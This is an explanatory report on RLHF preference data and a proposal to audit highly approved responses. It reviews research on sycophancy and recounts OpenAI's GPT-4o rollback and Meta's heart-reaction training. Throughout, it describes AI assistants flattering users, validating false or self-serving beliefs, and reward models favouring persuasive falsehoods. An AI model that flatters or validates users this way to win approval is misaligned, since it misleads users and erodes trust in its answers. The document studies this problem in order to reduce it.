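# Using high rater approval as a trigger for extra scrutiny in preference data

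## How approval becomes a training signal, and what the proposal would change

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on preference data, which consists of records of which response people chose or how they scored it. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model more likely to produce the sort of response that people approved of. A rater is anyone whose judgment enters the data, whether a paid annotator who compares answers or a user who taps a thumbs-up. Approval is a rater's recorded favourable judgment. Quality is how good the response proves to be when its accuracy, usefulness and later effects on the user are checked more fully, which makes it harder to measure than approval.

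Approval and quality overlap enough that training on approval has become standard. But people also like flattery, agreement and charm, and a recorded vote does not show whether the rater was responding to these or to quality. One possible safeguard is to give responses with very high approval a second, slower review before training rewards them.

### From one vote to a changed model

Suppose a user pastes in a business plan for a café and asks whether the café can break even in four months. The assistant writes two responses. Response A calls the plan impressive and the timetable realistic, while Response B points out that the plan leaves out rent. A rater reads both and picks Response A.

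That choice is one item of preference data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's 2026 textbook, also describes five-step and eight-step scales for how much better one response is, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in consumer products. Developers often reduce the finer scales to a plain win or loss before training. They collect judgments because most people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. As Lambert points out, the winner need not be correct. Raters only have to prefer it to the alternative, so one response would have won even if both had missed the rent.

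People cannot score every response that a model writes during training, so developers fit a second model to the votes. This reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a prediction of approval. The usual link between the numbers and the votes is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is

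P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The predicted probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *Lecture 2* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert derives the loss for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response wins. The loss is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point below. A pair scored in the wrong order also shifts the scores more.

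The formula also works in reverse, from votes to scores. If raters prefer responses like A to responses like B in 73 of every 100 votes, the reward model ends up scoring responses like A about one point higher, whether the raters valued the content or enjoyed the compliment.

Reinforcement learning then uses the scores to train the assistant. The assistant writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this loop for ChatGPT, where the reward signals include users' approval, correctness and safety.

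Pushed too far, the loop goes wrong. A reward model is an imperfect copy of its raters, and hard training against it yields responses that score well without helping anyone more. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

training reward = reward-model score − λ × KL

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model. Each response that the trained model writes has a ratio, its probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model, and the KL is the average logarithm of these ratios. Two identical models have a KL of zero. The number λ sets how heavily training penalizes the drift.

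This trade-off can turn a moderate preference among raters into something the model does almost every time. Lambert's *Lecture 10* derives the ideal solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose A and B are the only two responses, equally likely at the start, and A scores one point higher. At λ = 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. At λ = 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and at λ = 0.1 more than 99.9%. Real training stops short of the ideal solution but moves toward it, so a response that about a quarter of raters voted against can become what nearly every user gets.

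Most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some recent recipes for models that carry out long tasks with software tools, such as those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave it out.

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the assistant. In best-of-N, the assistant writes N responses and the user receives the one with the highest score. If one draft in ten flatters the user, and flattering drafts always outscore the rest, the user sees flattery 10% of the time with a single draft and 81% of the time with the best of 16. Some developers then fine-tune the assistant on the winning drafts, a procedure called rejection sampling, which teaches the assistant to write the kind of response that scores highest.

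### Sycophancy and warranted agreement

Response A is sycophantic, which means it agrees with or praises the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification. If the plan had included rent and the sums had been right, the same words would have been warranted agreement. It is also warranted to accept a user's real preference or to acknowledge that a bad week was bad.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, builds this distinction into its measurements. A language model grader first labels the user's claim as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or impossible to verify. It then sorts the response into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction,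 and a strong challenge to a valid claim counts as the opposite fault. On 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The method depends on knowing whether the user was right, which can't be determined from the warmth of the wording.

Researchers define sycophancy differently. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts only agreement with a false belief that the user's message reveals. This definition is clear for questions with a right answer, but it leaves out lavish praise for a poor poem.

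*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the disagreement. It reviews 70 papers and reports a survey in which 106 researchers rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). About 94% of the researchers agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they disagreed about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, where 1 would mean that any one expert could stand in for the others. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while deference through tone or the avoidance of criticism averaged 0.21, close to neutral.

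Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. Anyone who asks auditors to look for sycophancy will therefore have to list the behaviours that count, or two auditors may look for different things.

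### What the proposal would change

Under the proposal, very high approval flags a response for an audit, which is a second, slower judgment made with information the first rater lacked. An auditor of the café plan, for example, would have some local rents and the time to redo the sums. The flag doesn't change the label or the reward. Only the audit's finding can change them, and a response that proves accurate and useful goes into training with its full score.

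A developer has two simpler options. One is to reward the response as usual, as the procedure above does. The other is to lower the reward for any response with very high approval. This penalty needs no auditors, but it applies equally to responses that people loved for solving their problems, and it would train the assistant to give slightly disappointing responses.

Ordinary quality control catches careless raters and confusing tasks, but it doesn't single out highly approved responses for scrutiny. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists the standard tools as measuring how far annotators agree, giving them tasks with known answers, retraining them, and filtering out poor data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase for annotators of Community Alignment, a large preference dataset, and that the organisers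 removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

Agreement filters go a step further and can discard the judgment of a rater who noticed a problem. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected three to five judgments on each pair of responses, on a scale from −3 to 3. It kept the three judgments closest to one another, and dropped the pair if even those lay more than two points apart. This is a sensible defence against random error. But if four raters of the café plan favour A by 3, 3, 3 and 2 points, and a fifth notices the missing rent and favours B by 2, the filter keeps the three 3s and the dataset records a unanimous, maximal preference for A.

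Collecting more votes tends to cancel raters' independent errors, but not a leaning they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes this argument about annotators who work under stress, and concludes that agreement-based checks would miss the resulting bias. The paper offers a hypothesis and no data, but the arithmetic holds for any shared taste. If each of five raters independently has a 73% chance of preferring A, the majority will prefer A 87% of the time. Adding raters raises that percentage and makes the result look more certain, even though A is no better.

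Automated cleaning does not provide this extra scrutiny. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 methods for removing or correcting unreliable preference data. One method ranks pairs by how far the chosen response outscores the rejected one, and treats the 10% to 40% of pairs with the smallest margins as mislabelled. Responses that won by the largest margins are therefore the last to be flagged.

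Some existing checks do cover popular responses. Several of the 13 methods in Yeh and Li's comparison re-score every pair, using a language model as judge or a committee of six reward models, and every annotation in *HelpSteer2* (2024) went through at least two human reviews. But none of the 13 methods singles out the best-liked responses for extra scrutiny. A committee of reward models may also score responses much as the raters did if the models were trained on similar votes.

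### Where approval can be too high

A single response can be flagged if it wins every vote or gets a reward-model score far above its rivals. One thumbs-up is very weak evidence, so such a flag needs several judgments. The audit then determines what happens to that response alone.

Raters can also favor a whole kind of response too much. For example, replies praising a user's business plan might win 80% of their comparisons, while other replies about business plans win half. No single reply would look odd, so someone would have to group the data to see the pattern. Auditors would then check a sample, and the developer could change how much the whole group counts in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly recommend that developers audit and reweight groups of preference data, defined by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the type of content,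 so that pressure to agree is not concentrated where users need correction. They did not test this recommendation, and they do not select groups for unusually high approval.

At the largest scale, the proposal would apply to whole model versions. Developers compare versions with A/B tests, giving each version to a share of users and seeing which one people like better. Under the proposal, high approval in such a test would trigger an audit that delays the release. After withdrawing a GPT-4o update that test users had liked, OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests look good. That commitment is weaker than the proposal because it lets OpenAI block a well-liked version over other warnings but does not treat high approval itself as a warning.

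A limited search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no published test of the complete rule. Such a test would compare a model trained after auditing and correcting the highest-rated responses with one trained after the same number of audits on randomly chosen responses. Without that comparison, the case for the rule depends on separate tests of whether raters approve of worse responses, very high scores predict faults, auditors with more time and information judge better, and training on their corrections improves a model without making it less helpful.

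## Do people approve of worse responses? Evidence from ratings

Auditing well-liked responses is useful only if some of them were rated highly for bad reasons. To test this, researchers have checked such responses for accuracy, for agreement with the user, or for their effect on what the user believes and does. They have used data from paid comparisons, public votes, thumbs-up buttons and controlled experiments. People reward agreement, usually by a small margin, but much more in some settings than in others.

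### Agreement with the user helps a response win

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the qualities that made responses win in HH-RLHF. This dataset records choices that crowdworkers made between pairs of responses for Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude assistants. The researchers took 15,000 pairs from the part of the dataset about helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A feature counted as +1 if response A had more of it, −1 if B did, and 0 if there was no difference. They then estimated a weight for each feature from the crowdworkers' choices:

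P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₃f₂₃)))

Here f is the value of a feature and w is its weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the difference between the two scores split into 23 parts. Because the calculation fits all the weights together, the weight on agreement shows how much agreement helped a response when truthfulness and the other features were equal. The researchers also assumed at the outset that every weight was probably close to zero, so a large weight required clear support in the data.

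The 23 features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreeing with the user's beliefs and being truthful each made a response more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24. When Sharma and colleagues varied the details of the analysis, agreement remained among the most predictive features, though it did not always rank first.

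The control for truthfulness relies on GPT-4's judgment, so an error that GPT-4 missed could still distort the result. The agreement feature also includes agreement with users who were right, which crowdworkers should reward.

A second experiment used 266 misconceptions, so the user was always wrong. For each one, a model wrote one response that corrected the user with an explanation and another that agreed with the user. To make the agreeing response as persuasive as possible, the researchers sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions, which were the ones Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

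These crowdworkers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves, made mistakes because they failed to recognize well-written falsehoods. An auditor with access to sources could correct many of these mistakes. The experiment doesn't measure how much people enjoy hearing that their own beliefs are correct.

The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually outscored the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

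### The size of the effect depends on the dataset

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to HH-RLHF with a larger sample and added two other datasets. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote between two responses, usually from different models. In Community Alignment, which is meant to capture diverse values, annotators from five countries choose among four responses. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. Their grader scored every response for agreeableness on a scale from 0 to 6.

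They then split Community Alignment's four-way choices into pairs and compared winning responses with losing ones. The margin is the share of pairs in which the winner was more agreeable, minus the share in which the loser was.

| Dataset | Winner more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Winner less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
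| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 56% maximum that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature. But they come from a simpler comparison that does not hold truthfulness or clarity equal, so some of the more agreeable responses may have won for other reasons. The effect went in the same direction when Bhattacharjee and colleagues used two other language models as graders. They also cite an earlier analysis of four preference datasets that found more sycophancy in winning responses than in losing ones, though the differences were again small.

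An average margin combines cases where agreeing with the user was warranted and cases where it was sycophantic, so the researchers sorted the pairs by what the user had claimed and whether the claim was valid.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
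| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference was for warranted agreement, and the margins for valid claims were among the largest in HH-RLHF. The worrying figure is the +23.4 margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena. An example would be the claim that a friend who forgot a birthday deserves to have her secrets told. Voters there favored the agreeable response more strongly for claims like this than for correct statements of fact.

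Annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on the same kind of claim. They also marked down agreement with users' unsupported beliefs about themselves (a margin of −7.7). Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how each project collected its judgments. Chatbot Arena voters may choose the response they like, while annotators for a project about values may think harder about what a response endorses. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the claims and responses also differ across the three datasets. Researchers could test it directly by showing raters the same pairs under each set of instructions.

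The margin also did not vary consistently with the importance of the topic. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, it rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and hardly changed in Community Alignment. Auditing every popular high-stakes response would therefore focus on the right responses in Chatbot Arena but the wrong ones in HH-RLHF. The preference for validating responses was stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement, which makes this a better sign than the importance of the topic.

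The researchers also counted how often winning and losing responses agreed with a claim they should have challenged. Winning responses did so only slightly more often than losing ones in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about as often in Community Alignment. This weakens the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because raters like it. Human feedback could still teach flattery, because a model trained on many examples of warranted agreement may learn that agreement is generally rewarded.

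### Thumbs-up in real conversations

A comparison between two responses captures a first impression. Users of a finished product can rate a conversation after it has run for dozens of messages, and sometimes after they have acted on it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for three risks:

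- Reality distortion: the assistant may lead the user into false beliefs, for example by confirming that a series of coincidences proves that someone is spying on them.
- Value distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for example by accepting its verdict that a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending romantic messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

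Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This held across subject areas. Reality distortion most often came from the assistant sycophantically validating what the user already believed, and the assistant rarely invented things outright.

When the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred, the share of thumbs-up ratings fell well below the baseline for value and action distortion but stayed above it for reality distortion. Part of this contrast follows from how the researchers identified harm. The signs of action distortion often include regret, as when a user sends a message that the assistant drafted and comes back to complain that "it wasn't me". Someone who regrets the advice is likely to give it a thumbs-down. A user who has come to believe in an imaginary conspiracy has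 no such reason to complain and may even thank the assistant. Waiting for later ratings would therefore reveal some bad advice but few false beliefs.

These data have limits that matter for an audit rule. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so it can't show which response pleased the user. Nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who choose to leave a rating may also differ from those who don't. The results show that approval and risk occur together, but not that the risky behaviour earned the approval.

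The risks are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, severe reality distortion risk appeared in 0.076%. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1% of those about software development. Once an auditor knows the topic, a thumbs-up adds little information. If 8% of rated conversations about relationships were risky, and users approved of 90% of the risky ones and 80% of all conversations on the topic, then 9% of the approved conversations would be risky. An auditor who read only those would find barely more problems than one who read relationship conversations at random.

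### What the highest reward-model scores pick out

All these comparisons are about approval in general, while the audit rule applies to very high approval. Best-of-N tests are closer to that case because they keep only the response that a reward model scores highest.

*Who's in Charge?* includes such a test. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might draw out disempowering advice, meaning advice with one of the three risks. A smaller model, instructed to give such advice, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that produced it most often, then drew 32 new responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A grader marked which of these responses were disempowering. For example, if a user asked whether to leave a partner, telling them to leave or stay would count as disempowering, but asking what they wanted from the relationship would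 not.

The researchers then selected the best of N responses with a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they simulated one selector that always avoided disempowering responses and another that always chose them. The responses selected with the standard reward model were disempowering about as often as drafts picked at random, even though better alternatives were often available among the 32 drafts. On these prompts, an auditor who checked the highest-scoring responses would therefore have found about as many problems as one who checked a random sample.

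The prompts were artificial and chosen to provoke bad advice. The grader was also noisy. It sometimes gave different marks to responses with no apparent difference, or to identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". A modest tendency in either direction could have gone unnoticed.

In the older study, Sharma, Tong and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2 to choose the best of up to 32 responses. This made the responses less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem, which are both forms of sycophancy. Even so, the chosen responses were more sycophantic than those the same reward model chose when its input began with a request for truthful answers.

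The shortfall was clearer on the misconceptions. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 responses to each misconception and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses still agreed with the user. A perfect judge of truth choosing from the same responses would have reduced this to about 25%. Choosing by score still favoured the truth somewhat, whereas some forms of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning of Claude 2.

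These results weaken the case for using a high reward-model score as the only trigger for an audit. They may not apply to raw user approval, because Anthropic trained both reward models on more than users' thumbs-ups. A reward model trained only on thumbs-ups might score the risky conversations higher, as users did.

### Advice about the user's own conduct

Experiments can give similar people different responses, which provides a comparison that thumbs-up data lack. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments of this kind with 2,405 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* in *Science*.

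In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose four disputes in which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read either a response that took the poster's side or one that agreed with the readers. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with an assistant that either supported or criticized them.

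The supportive responses raised participants' ratings of how much they were in the right by 62% and 43% in the two imagined disputes and by 25% in the live chats, compared with the other groups. They lowered willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship by 28%, 21% and 10%, respectively. Participants still rated these responses as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for the first imagined-dispute experiment and the live chats. In both, quality ratings were 9% higher for the sycophantic assistant, willingness to return was 13% higher and trust was 6% to 9% higher.

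For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a standard independent of the participant's opinion, and by that standard people rated the worse response higher. The live chats are harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to keep their position.

The comparison also limits what the result shows. In the live chats, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical assistant to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most people would rather talk to someone who supports them than someone who accuses them. An assistant that acknowledged the user's side and then raised the other person's might have been rated as highly as the sycophantic one. Each participant also talked to only one assistant, so the experiment compares ratings from separate groups, not choices between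 two replies.

Raters would find it hard to correct for this effect by themselves. Participants described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that the advice came from a person significantly changed how much the advice affected their judgment. An auditor who searched for gushing language would therefore miss neutral responses that wrongly tell users they were not at fault.

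In another large experiment, participants did not prefer more sycophantic advice. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The assistant used flattering language and offered more arguments for the option each participant already leaned toward. On average, its advice still moved people away from their initial leanings. Most of the experts Schwardmann surveyed had not predicted this benefit, which weakened as the advice became more sycophantic.

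The two sets of results are compatible if people's reaction to sycophancy depends on the question. Cheng and colleagues asked people about conflicts in which their own behaviour was at issue, and contrasted support with condemnation. Schwardmann covered a much wider range of decisions and varied the amount of sycophancy. The topic can't be the whole explanation, since the moderating effect of the advice appeared in both moral and non-moral tasks. An experiment on personal conflicts that compared supportive, critical and balanced assistants would help separate the explanations. For now, the evidence that people reward sycophancy is stronger for disputes about their own conduct than for decisions in general.

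### High ratings with no preference behind them

Some high ratings reflect neither quality nor flattery. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) critiques the assumption that ratings record real preferences, using PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. In 44 cases, the same person rated the same response to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points.

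One person gave the same routine greeting from the assistant scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave an accurate answer about geocaching a score of 89 on one occasion and 15 on another. In a third case, the rater gave scores of 91 and 50 to a response that merely repeated the user's sentence.

Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", a term from survey research for answers that people give when they have no real opinion. In another 14, the rater seemed to apply a different standard each time. For instance, a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got both 87 and 54, perhaps because the rater saw it as balanced when giving the higher score and evasive when giving the lower. They attributed four cases, including the echoed sentence, to inattention or confusion about the task. The last case seemed to reflect a real but unsettled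 opinion.

These proportions describe only ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't show that most ratings are meaningless. In a wider set of 683 pairs of very similar items, each pair rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of pairs. Inattention can't explain all of these inconsistencies, because raters who had passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings.

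Collecting more ratings may not cancel these errors, because some of them are in the same direction. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A developer who averages everyone's ratings may therefore get a more lenient verdict than the more consistent raters would give.

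High scores for empty responses need a different remedy from high scores earned through flattery. A rater can tell without a long fact-check that a response that only echoes the prompt doesn't answer it. Showing the same response to that rater again, or to a second rater, would expose many of these cases with little extra work.

### When high approval is a warning

High approval is least suspicious when the rater can tell whether the response is right. Agreement with valid factual claims accounts for some of the largest margins in HH-RLHF, and an auditor would want to keep that agreement. Even in the misconception experiment, where the false responses were unusually persuasive, crowdworkers usually preferred a correction with an explanation.

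High approval deserves more suspicion when users ask about their own conduct, their relationships or a belief that nobody has checked. The evidence for this comes from votes on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, thumbs-up ratings from Claude users and experiments on personal conflicts, each of which has different weaknesses. Community Alignment is the exception, so a developer should check for the pattern in its own data before basing a rule on it.

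Even in these areas, one favourable vote is weak evidence of a fault. When two responses in Chatbot Arena differ in how agreeable they are, knowing which one won raises the chance of identifying the more agreeable one from 50% to 59%, and that response may also be right. In HH-RLHF, agreeable responses to claims about the user's own work or actions had an advantage of 15.1 points when the claim was valid and 8.6 points when nobody could verify it. A vote for praise of the café plan could belong to either group, and only someone who knew the rents could tell which.

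The ratings therefore give developers more reason to audit a highly approved response if it also endorses a claim the rater could not check or takes the user's side in a personal conflict. Developers have less reason to audit a response only because its reward-model score is very high, since top-scoring responses did not generally tend to be worse in the best-of-N tests.

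## What happened when models were trained to win approval

The ratings in the last section came from people judging existing responses. Training on such ratings changes what a model writes, so a mild preference among users can become a consistent pattern in its responses. OpenAI and Meta both reported that when they trained models on the reactions of ordinary users, approval rose but other things got worse. An academic experiment also tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing, but its results call for more caution because later researchers found serious faults in it.

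### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had given it five major updates in about a year, each combining changes that the company had first tested separately. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI later wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical case, suppose flattery lowers a response's score on the main signal by 1 point and raises its score on the thumbs signal by 2. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.4, so training discourages it. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.2, so training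 encourages it.

OpenAI's account gives neither the actual weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI's teams reached a firmer conclusion, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model gave high scores too easily.

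Before release, offline tests of chat, personality, and skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then gave a handful of candidate versions to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

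In the last check, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH by hand and said it felt off. They found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user.

Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if that discussion never reached the formal test results. Even so, the people who overruled the team may have had a clearer warning available than a vague sense that something was wrong. More evidence may emerge, since 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT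 Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had liked it. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Complaints about flattery started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

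### Whether a flag would have stopped the update

The proposal would apply here to a whole model. HH won unusually high approval, and people with different information gave it a second, slower judgment. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have treated the A/B result as a reason to wait for that judgment, but it used the result as a reason to set the judgment aside.

The company has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative warnings about problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, even when approval is high. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

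A flag on high approval would almost certainly have caught HH, which stood out in its test. But it would also catch nearly every other version that reaches a launch decision, because developers choose the versions that users like. Flagging every winner would therefore mean auditing every release. With about five major updates a year, OpenAI could do that, and it was already doing a version of it. Its checks lacked a measure of sycophancy and the authority to delay the launch.

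A stricter rule, which flags only an unusually large gain over the previous version, has a different weakness, because the previous version may itself be sycophantic. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote after the HH episode that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI restored GG anyway to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If HH had been only as popular as GG, a rule based on gains would have passed it.

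Individual messages gave an earlier warning. In March, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people amazed by their conversations with ChatGPT. These users felt that it knew them better than any human did and was revealing deep truths about the cosmos. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. This is the clearest example in the episode of extreme approval prompting scrutiny, and it depended on what users wrote, since a count of thumbs-ups would have shown only that they were satisfied.

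An auditor who read only one of HH's responses might not have noticed much. A reporter for Fortune (2025) asked ChatGPT for comments on an outline and got praise such as "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". She enjoyed it until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that an idea was second-rate. One response isn't enough to tell, because the outline may have been good. An auditor would have to submit several outlines of known quality and check whether the praise varied with the quality. For the café plan, that means submitting it once with the rent and once without.

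The audit would also need to cover different uses separately. Lambert raises the possibility that the new version was a far better assistant for most interactions and failed only at personal reflection and debate, which an average over all conversations could hide. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the response. Thumbs ratings from users always have this problem, which an auditor with no stake in the outline avoids.

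OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published during the rollback, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The change would help if OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by, say, asking users a month later whether the advice had worked. Counting how many users came back would not help, because they were already coming back to HH more often.

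### Meta's heart reactions

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models to get heart reactions from users of the Meta AI chatbot. Meta had used return visits to choose this measure of approval. Users give a heart by pressing and holding a response and picking the emoji, and only about one message in 1,000 gets one. Hearts are most common in recommendations, personal writing and chats in which users bond with the AI, and people often use them to close a conversation warmly.

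The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to retention. According to Han and colleagues, users who gave hearts to a 10-point larger share of responses on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was linked to 5% higher odds. These are correlations, adjusted for how heavily people used the chatbot on that first day. People who already liked the product may have given more hearts and stayed longer.

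To turn hearts into a reward, the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. The model scored a response with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real heart rate. Han and colleagues suggested using it, along with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to stop any release that users would love less. This reverses the proposal, because the model would flag a release for a low score rather than a high one.

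They then trained three versions of a chatbot based on Llama 3, Meta's open language model. All three were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

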